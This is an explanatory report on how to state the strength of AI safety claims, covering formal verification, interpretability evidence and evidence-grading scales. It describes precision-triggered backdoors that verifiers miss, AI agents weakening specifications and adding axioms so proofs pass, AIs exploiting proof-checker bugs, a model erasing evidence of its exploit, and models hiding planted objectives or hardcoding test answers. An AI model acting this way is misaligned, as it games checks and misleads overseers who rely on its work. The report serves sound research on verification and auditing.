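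Programs that verify neural networks have a similar weakness because they usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors could make such verifiers give wrong results. They argue that a verifier that does not account for rounding gives no guarantee against a malicious input or network.

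### The system in the proof and the system in use

A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still prove something about a different network from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that most verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas users run an approximation whose results depend on the order of the calculations. On an ordinary computer, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware, software and the number of pictures processed at once can all change the order.

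Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result to switch on a backdoor. The network was 98% accurate when the backdoor was off, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when the computer's number precision switched the backdoor on.

They then tried to find the backdoors with eight verifiers, one in three configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition, though no environment in the study triggered that second backdoor.

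Ordinary networks do not contain such traps, so the gap matters most when the people who supply a network have a reason to deceive the people who verify it. Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in an environment that fixes the order of calculation and having the verifier follow that order exactly, but they offer no general solution.

Lean-zip also had a gap of this kind. Fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs had assumed to be correct. The error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

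Kaashoek and Zeldovich narrowed the gap by proving their theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They still needed a model of the hardware, which they checked by running short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and proving that the model allowed each result they observed. The link between the theorem and a real machine therefore rests on testing, which is good evidence but not proof.

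### One certificate worked through

Randomized smoothing, a certificate that depends on a sample, is an example of how these parts fit together. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that the original classifier would label "cat". If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier answers "cat". The theorem guarantees the same answer for every picture that is closer to the original than

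R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 gives 0 and 0.99 gives 2.33. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

To see why the formula holds, suppose an attacker changes the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, and some copies may cross into the region that the classifier labels "dog". For a given p, the worst boundary between the two regions is flat and at right angles to the move. The share of copies labelled "cat" then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size.

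A program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, in four steps:

1. It draws 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label.
2. It draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards.
3. It calculates a lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson method.
4. If the limit is above one half, it puts the limit into the formula and issues the certificate. Otherwise it abstains.

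Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat". The lower limit for p is then 98.9%, and R is 0.57. If p were known to be exactly 99%, R would be 0.58, so the uncertainty reduces R by only 0.01. The reduction is larger when all the copies are labelled "cat", because R then cannot exceed 0.95. Even a million unanimous copies would raise it only to 1.09.

A radius of 0.57 is small. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an attacker who changed every value equally could change each by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel is usually a much larger change than this radius allows.

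The specification also requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct, so a picture of a dog labeled "cat" can still receive a certificate.

Even this narrow certificate can fail in practice. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein showed in 2023 that rounding can invalidate the guarantee. In one example, the certified radius was 1.26, but a change of 0.8 altered the answer. The deployed classifier also estimates its answer from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so it can occasionally give a label other than the certified one.

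Each certificate covers one picture and the images within a certain distance, or radius, of it. Cohen and colleagues reported that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test pictures. Calling it "a certified robust classifier" would overstate this result, and the 49% itself rests on a sample of pictures.

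### Proofs that use a model's inner workings

Other proofs depend on understanding how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. These bounds are claims about a rate, but the proofs account for every possible input.

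With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are about 17 million inputs, and a computer can simply try them all. Ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would already allow 10⁵⁰. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to avoid most of the trials. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, a program can check those two steps separately and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a way to grade explanations, because a faithful one gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. (Whether an explanation identifies real causes is a matter for interpretability.)

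The method has been shown to work only on toy models. Gross and colleagues used transformers with a single layer and without some standard components. In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer that had learned a mathematical operation. Their proofs took about 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The main obstacle to larger models is that an explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the small leftover errors add up when a proof has to assume the worst about each one. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could use heuristic estimates of the typical case instead. These might work for larger models, but they would no longer be constructive guarantees.

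### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something much more ambitious. They want AI systems to come with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about their effects on the world. Each guarantee would need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
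- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because tests are reliable only if real use resembles them, and a deceptive system might be able to tell the two apart.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" more broadly than most readers would expect. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check) and count a guarantee as strong from level 8 up. Their definition also allows an estimate of the probability of harm that becomes exact only with unlimited computing power. Two systems could therefore both be "guaranteed safe" when one has a proof and the other has an estimate, so a label should state which one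 a claim rests on.

Dalrymple and colleagues take seriously the obvious objection that the physical world is too complicated to model and that nobody can define human harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler stand-in measure may work until a capable system optimises for it, and then stop matching what people meant.

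Their first reply about the world model is that it can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This avoids overstating the guarantee but can make it nearly useless. Over 1,000 steps, the lower bound is only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000, and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker because the AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can choose a predictable one, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

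Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone who has to review the argument, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with specifications for narrow tasks. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this seems more achievable than proving that a chatbot never causes harm. But someone would still have to decide which sequences to forbid, and the proof might not cover a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them later.

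### What AI-written proofs have changed

Formal verification used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof, published in 2009, took around 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough, but the drop in effort is very large. Each time the researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

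*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using AI to prove production cryptographic code correct. Anthropic has produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

*Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker for use inside the Linux kernel. AI tools wrote the paper's proofs, but nobody has to trust those tools, because a separate program checks every step. The paper states, "We do not rely on the AI tools for the correctness of our proofs."

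Readers still have to trust the specification. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, or weakened a guarantee until it guaranteed nothing. One agent altered the operating system's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised. The researchers responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and automatically listing the axioms behind the main theorem. That theorem also protected against many mistakes in the intermediate specifications, because its proof would fail if the pieces did not fit together.

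AI has also made checkers less trustworthy, at least for now. After the forged Collatz disproof, Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". An AI trained to get proofs accepted might find and use such a bug, so it is sensible to treat its proofs as untrusted and check them with an up-to-date kernel and a second checker.

These projects can support claims about the software around a language model, but none of them proves anything about how the model itself behaves. The xv6 theorem guarantees that an unverified program running in a sandbox cannot modify any files except those its parent had already opened for it. The theorem does not restrict what the program prints, which could include a fake command prompt.

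### Aviation's rules for replacing tests with proof

Aircraft engineers have had to decide when a proof can replace a test. DO-333, published in 2011, is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proofs for software on the A380.

Under DO-333, a developer can substitute proof for some reviews and tests if it meets several conditions. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must justify every assumption and, if the proof is about source code, show that the property survives compilation. Tests can reveal code that serves no requirement, so a developer who drops them must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. Some tests on the actual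 flight computer are still required, since a proof cannot show that the hardware matches the model.

AI developers could adopt the same conditions. A company that wanted to shorten its testing of a sandbox because it had a proof would first have to show that the proof applied to the version in use, and would still have to run some attacks on the real system. Certification is also a reason to record the checker's version. Brossard notes that if engineers had used Lean for evidence under DO-333, the July bug would have undermined that evidence until someone rechecked the proofs with a corrected kernel.

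### The label for a guarantee

The label needs six fields. The example is the main theorem about xv6.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theorem | The formal statement, with a plain translation | After the specified commands, the console shows only permitted output |
| Domain | Inputs and conditions covered | Every run of the modelled eight-core machine, including power cuts; a stated set of commands |
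| Specification and its author | What counts as correct, who wrote it, and which harms it leaves out | Permitted console output; Kaashoek and Zeldovich; leaves out data leaks and failure to respond |
| Checker | Name, version and any second check | Rocq, a proof assistant; the researchers later moved the proofs to Lean |
| Trusted components | Whatever the proof assumes to be correct | Rocq; the models of the processor, memory and devices |
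| Link to deployment | How someone checked that the proof applies to the real system | Theorem about the exact compiled file; hardware model tested against three systems |

The last field is often the weakest, so it deserves its own label. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that the steps in a safety argument should be deductive wherever possible, which often means adding a claim that the author left unstated. Their example includes the claim that "the tested software is the actual software". An argument that rests on a proof needs a similar claim, that the verified system is the one in use, and the support for that claim will usually be testing or judgement.

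With this label, Kaashoek and Zeldovich could write: "We have proved that, on our model of an eight-core RISC-V computer, this compiled version of xv6 prints only permitted output in response to the commands we specified." They should identify the exact compiled file, for example by its cryptographic hash, because any change to the source code produces a new file that the old proof does not cover.

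## Claims that rest on interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain the language model itself, which proofs about a sandbox or an operating system do not do. They study the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on. A safety report that mentions a model's "deception feature" relies on their work. Such claims are easy to overstate because words like "represents" imply something about cause and effect that many of the usual experiments cannot show.

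Four tools are common:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether the model will refuse, from its activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to label each one.
- Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run of the model with those from another run and measures how the output changes.
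- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

### Three rungs and the words they allow

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to interpretability, using refusal as an example.

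Association means that two things occur together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this supports the claim that refusal "is decodable from" that layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal. An earlier layer may have detected something else, such as an alarming word, that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether changing one thing changes another. If they replace a layer's activations and the model refuses more often, they can write that intervening on that layer changes how often the model refuses the prompts they tested. They have not shown that they found the refusal mechanism, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak.

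A counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, if a prompt got past a model's safeguards, would the model have refused it had one activation been different? Unlike a doctor, who can't replay a patient's treatment, researchers can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed. But Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers must still specify what stays fixed, and the answer covers only that run.

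For their study of published papers, Joshi and colleagues sorted common verbs by rung:

| Rung | Typical evidence | Words it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes; lists of the text that activates a feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Patching, steering, removing a component | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
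| Counterfactual | Tests of whether a component is necessary or the only one | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "computes", "the circuit" |

Claims that use the words in the last row need evidence from more than one counterfactual. "Computes" describes how the model works in general, so a single rerun would not justify it. "Encodes" is ambiguous even within the paper, because the guide for annotators puts it on the counterfactual rung but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Authors who mean only that a probe worked should write "is decodable from".

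### Why one working circuit may not be the only one

A circuit is a set of components that researchers believe carries out a task together. If patching the set changes the behaviour, the set is sufficient to change it, but another set might be sufficient too. Removing a component that normally carries out the task may have little effect, because networks can contain backup pathways that take over.

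*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature and got the change they expected. They then activated a direction at right angles to it and got the same change. The effect was real, but they could not tell from it which direction the model normally uses.

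Peer review does not always catch such problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks carry out the same mathematical operation. In a follow-up on compact proofs, Wilson Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were partly correct, but that the studies' methods had made the accounts impossible to compare.

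Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by restoring the circuit's activations in a disrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, and by disrupting them in a normal run to see whether it stops. Repeating the search from different starting points may turn up other circuits. Until someone has ruled out the alternatives, the evidence supports writing "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

### How often papers claim too much

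Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, recorded the rung that each paper's method reached and the rung that its wording implied. The wording implied a higher rung than the method reached for 53.5% of the claims (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", but 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, such as a probing result reported as "the model encodes". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space does not explain the overstatement.

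The 53.5% figure depends on how the annotators treated ordinary phrases. "The circuit" may just be a name for the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. They also counted "may encode" as "encodes", reasoning that a hurried reader might miss the hedge. Some of the two-rung gaps would have disappeared if they had treated "encodes" as their own checklist does.

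Using language models as annotators adds uncertainty. Seven models classified the same claims independently, and their agreement on the wording was moderate. It scored 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on only 34% of the claims. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with one fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims, which is below the entire published interval. That interval accounts for the choice of papers but not for the choice of annotator or procedure.

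Language models judged that the wording exceeded the evidence in roughly 40% to 55% of claims, though the papers were not a random sample. The findings behind those claims may still be correct. Several groups had replicated the results of one paper whose wording was overstated.

### Assumptions that authors leave out

A claim can be on the right rung and still depend on unstated conditions. Lin and Liu use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which an experiment supports a particular causal conclusion.

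Researchers who use patching assume, among other things, that the circuit covers every route to the behaviour, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant route, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. Those who use sparse autoencoders assume, among other things, that the features are the model's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. As evidence against this, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. When researchers remove a neuron to see whether the model uses a concept, they assume that the concept is concentrated there. If it is spread over thousands of neurons, removing one will do nothing, even though the model uses the concept.

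Lin and Liu examined ten papers, several of them prominent, and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. One person did the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. Few abstracts would mention such a section even if the paper had one, so the audit adds little evidence, although Lin and Liu treat its result as robust.

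Their case for disclosure does not depend on the counts. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and to number the assumptions behind it. They also ask authors to explain, for each assumption, what would count against it and how the conclusion would change if it failed. In the label's terms, these assumptions belong with the linking assumption and are just as easy to leave out.

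### A stress test for attention heads

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, by showing that removing the head damages a behaviour, that a probe can read task information from it, and that restoring its activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether this evidence shows that the head carries the computation itself. If a head carries "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

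One test ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clock-time problems. Removing five attention heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely on these problems, and at most 1.6 times less likely on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the effect on clock-time problems. Quirke then moved that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the addition prompt's answer became about 3.4 times more likely.

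In the control, both prompts asked for the same operation, and the source prompt's answer became 3.8 times more likely. The activation therefore carried something broad about the source prompt, not addition in particular. Without the control, the experiment would have looked like a success.

Quirke tested heads in three models, and none transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered about eight of 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke interprets this null result cautiously. In a positive control, the method transferred a known task state when the prompt left the task open, raising the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same state could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The test might therefore miss a real computation in a head when the prompt gives a competing instruction.

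A related test shows how to state such a limit in numbers. While Qwen worked on two-step sums, Quirke added a direction that separates plus from minus. The answer switched to the other operation in none of 32 trials, which puts an upper limit of 10.9% on the switch rate (two-sided, at 95% confidence). Quirke had set 30% in advance as the effect worth detecting. The result rules out a large effect for that direction at that point in the network, but not for other directions or other points.

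### Plausible explanations of random networks

Researchers often use a language model to label features. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label, which researchers score by how well it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this score cannot distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely correlates with it.

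Running the same method on a network with random weights is a stricter check. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation of it cannot describe a learned concept. Thomas Heap and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders in 2025 and still found features that seemed interpretable and scored highly under automatic labelling. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported a similar problem with pictures that highlight what a network responded to. Some looked convincing but did not depend on the network or its training data.

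Features of a trained model can still be meaningful despite these results. Even a random network passes on patterns in its input, such as which word it has just received, and a feature can track those. But a labelling score means little on its own. If a method scored 0.80 on a trained model and 0.75 on a random one, only the difference could reflect anything the model had learned. Authors should report both scores.

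### Auditing and grading a finding

Lan and colleagues want standard audits for interpretability and give an invented medical example. A study claims to have found the components that make a model flag a patient's symptoms as urgent. The auditors fix the exact model, code and data, confirm that the altered patient descriptions are realistic, and reproduce the main result. But they then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they compare "urgent" directly with "not urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or the opposite effect, so the central claim fails.

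Lan and colleagues also built a simple scorecard. A language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and marks whether it contains evidence on ten points, including sufficiency, necessity, performance on new data and comparison with a random baseline. Their example passes eight. It fails the other two because it doesn't repeat the analysis with different random seeds or check whether tied choices during the search could have led to a different circuit. Both failures concern whether the circuit is unique, so the author could still claim to have found "a circuit". An appendix sketches, only as an illustration, how a program might turn such evidence into letter grades from A to E.

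They warn that guidelines should not become "definitive checklists of correctness" and that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their own examples support the warning. Under the scorecard, the medical study would have earned credit for a causal test because it used patching, and the auditors found the flaw only by recalculating the results. A scorecard based only on a paper's text is useful for spotting missing tests but is a poor way to identify badly done ones.

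### Judging a method by whether it works

Some researchers think this concern with causes is unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose a task that stands in for their real goal and judge a method by its success on that task. If a probe catches 95 of 100 known harmful requests, a developer can use it as an alarm without knowing whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

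This is a good answer for claims about the alarm, because they then rest on sampling, and the author can give a detection rate with an interval instead of a theory about the model. But Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature identified in chat-formatted text that did not generalise when the same model received ordinary web text.

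A developer who relies on a probe has to either retest it whenever conditions change or have causal evidence that explains when it will stop working. Causal evidence is more valuable against attackers, because no one can test a probe on attacks that haven't been invented yet.

### Interpretability and the four bases

A label needs both the rung, which describes the question an experiment answers, and the basis, which describes how someone produced the evidence. An average patching effect over 200 prompts is an intervention result that rests on sampling. A probe's accuracy also rests on sampling but shows only an association. Compact proofs give constructive guarantees. The claim "this feature means deception" usually rests on judgement, because a person or a language model chose the name after looking at examples.

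"No deception feature was found" is a failed-search claim. The search could have failed even if the model is deceptive, because the autoencoder may have no single feature for deception, someone may have given the feature a different name, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong part of the network.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows how much the choice of layer matters. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models: one describes an activation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Bazzani and Mossing applied one to models that had learned to keep a secret word. For six of the words, descriptions of activations from an early layer revealed the secret more reliably than descriptions of activations from layer 24, the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Finding no secret at layer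 24 would therefore be weak evidence that the rest of the network contains none.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced but did not eliminate these with a short final round of training that rewarded accurate statements. The remaining errors matter because Anthropic uses the tool to audit models before release. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had devised, the tool described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. On that evidence alone, an author could write that "the tool described the model's activations as an attempt to avoid detection", but not that the model intended to avoid detection.

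### Measuring sensitivity with planted objectives

Researchers can also plant an objective in a model to test how often a search of the model's internals would find it. In an early experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several methods the teams used, so the result does not give a detection rate for autoencoders alone.

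*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers planted three odd objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the model acted on the objective as when it did not. Suppressing those features removed the behaviour completely, which is intervention evidence. But the researchers trained an autoencoder on transcripts from prompts they knew would trigger each objective, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective could not do.

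The *AuditBench* experiments come closer to a real audit, because the investigating agent did not know what the behaviour was. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation only once in 16 runs with chat alone, but eight times with a sparse autoencoder. Even at that rate, failing to find the bias would be weak evidence that it was absent. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent was slightly less successful on average with tools that use model internals than with chat alone.

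Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent investigating the model still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty caused false alarms because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

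In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and, to isolate the effect of the method, adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could detect the quirk from activations still varied widely. It was often harder to detect when the researchers had blended it into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a real fault would arise. It was usually much harder to detect when the model had learned it from another model's outputs.

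A detection rate measured on planted faults may therefore overstate the rate for natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlate with how easily auditors find the behaviour, but does not claim that the relationship is causal.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected strange behaviours that models already had, instead of planting them, and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read activations than with the transcript alone, although all three had helped in audits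 of planted behaviours.

Most of the tools' outputs mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but not how they were connected. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits the ladder, because a tool that only reads activations gives evidence of association, but the agent needed to know the effect of a change. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow patching or steering, which would have come too close to running the experiment. Their result also concerns the causes of visible behaviour, so a tool that failed here might still reveal a hidden objective.

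### The label for an interpretability claim

Five fields go into the label alongside the basis. The example is Quirke's test of the clock-time heads.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rung | Association, intervention or counterfactual | Intervention |
| Intervention | What the researchers changed, and where | Removed five heads; restored the leading head; moved its activation between prompts |
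| Baseline | What the result has to beat, such as a random network or a matched control | Damage to other tasks; transfer between prompts with the same operation |
| Prompts covered | Number, source and format; model version | 25 hand-built items per task, fixed templates; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Alternatives excluded | Other explanations ruled out, and those still open | Ruled out: equal damage to every task. Open: other components may carry the operation |

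The evidence supports this wording: "On our clock-time prompts, removing these five heads damaged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers more than it did on our other tasks. Moving the leading head's activation did not specifically transfer addition." This wording does not include the claim that the heads "compute" time arithmetic.

A null result also needs the fields for a failed search, above all the control result. An author who found no deception feature could write: "We searched layer L of this version on N prompts and found no feature we would label as deception. The same procedure found K of M deceptive objectives we had planted by fine-tuning." If nobody has run this control, the author should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that the search would have found deception if it were there.

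## Choosing words, grades or numbers for the label

Most readers of a safety report look first for the verdict in its summary, which is usually a word such as "low" rather than a precise figure such as a detection rate. People in medicine, climate science, intelligence and engineering also summarise evidence in a few words or grades. Some of their scales rate how likely something is, some rate how good the evidence is, and others rate how much rigour a job demands. An author who borrows a scale has to know which of these it rates.

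### Grading evidence in medicine

Medical reviewers use a method called GRADE to rate how certain they are about an effect, such as a drug preventing heart attacks. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a review that uses GRADE, reprints the definitions of the method's four ratings. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate, and "moderate" means it is probably close. "Low" means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means it is probably substantially different.

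*What is GRADE?*, from BMJ Best Practice, explains that evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then look for five weaknesses, each of which can lower the rating by one or two levels. They can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, by Australia's NHMRC, the rating can't fall below very low, however many weaknesses there are.

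The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* gives the example of a single trial of whether an allergy treatment prevents asthma in children. The trial report did not describe how the children were randomised, nobody was blinded to who received the treatment, and 21% of the children were lost to follow-up. Reviewers would lower the evidence rating by two levels, from high to low. A reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. The handbook also recommends that reviewers say when a decision was close and give their reasons.

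All five weaknesses have counterparts in AI testing:

| Reason to lower the rating | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The grader misses failures, or the model recognises the test |
| Inconsistency | Similar tests give different results that nobody can explain |
| Indirectness | The tests used other prompts, another version or a weaker attacker than the claim covers |
| Imprecision | The upper bound is too high to settle the decision |
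| Publication bias | The developer chose which results to report |

The handbook also gives the example of the painkiller rofecoxib, whose effect on heart attacks appeared consistent across trials until the trials were separated by who assessed the outcomes. In trials where an external committee did so, patients on the drug had almost four times the risk of a heart attack, while the other trials showed no increase. Chance was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.01). AI evaluators could likewise compare results from a developer's own graders with those from independent graders, to check whether self-grading hides a risk.

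GRADE's reasons for raising a rating also apply to AI safety evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists one such reason, that the remaining bias would have worked against the result. If a model could not break into a network even after testers gave it extra access and switched off its safeguards, the test's bias toward success makes the failure more convincing.

GRADE's starting levels are harder to borrow. Medical researchers broadly agree that randomised trials are better evidence about treatments than observational studies, but whether a failed search is better evidence than a random sample depends on the claim. Anyone writing an AI safety argument therefore has to justify the starting level as well as each step down. GRADE also has no level for expert opinion, because an opinion is an interpretation of other evidence, and reviewers should describe that evidence. AI developers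 still have to rely on expert judgement, since some of their claims have little other support, but they can describe what the experts were interpreting.

GRADE also supplies standard wording for each level of certainty, listed in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they call the effects "very uncertain". Someone writing an AI safety argument could copy this wording. The level names need more care, because readers of a risk report may take "low" to mean low risk rather than weak evidence. Writing "low certainty" or "low risk" in full avoids the confusion.

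### Two ratings for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, rates confidence and likelihood separately. Under its 2010 guidance, authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They combine these two ratings into one of five confidence levels. If the evidence also supports a probability, they can add a likelihood term with a fixed range, such as "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. The guidance warns authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

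With a separate confidence rating, readers can tell whether a 1% estimate rests on thousands of cases or on a hunch. When evidence is limited, IPCC authors can describe it without giving a likelihood. This would suit many claims about AI better than an invented probability.

"Agreement" means less in AI safety than in climate science. Many independent groups study the climate and publish their results, while most of the evidence about a new AI model comes from the company that built it. Sixteen employees who give the same answer in a survey share an employer and have seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the company and an outside evaluator with its own tests.

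### Fixed ranges for intelligence analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, also gives probability words fixed ranges. Its ranges differ from the IPCC's:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "Remote" or "almost no chance", 1–5% |

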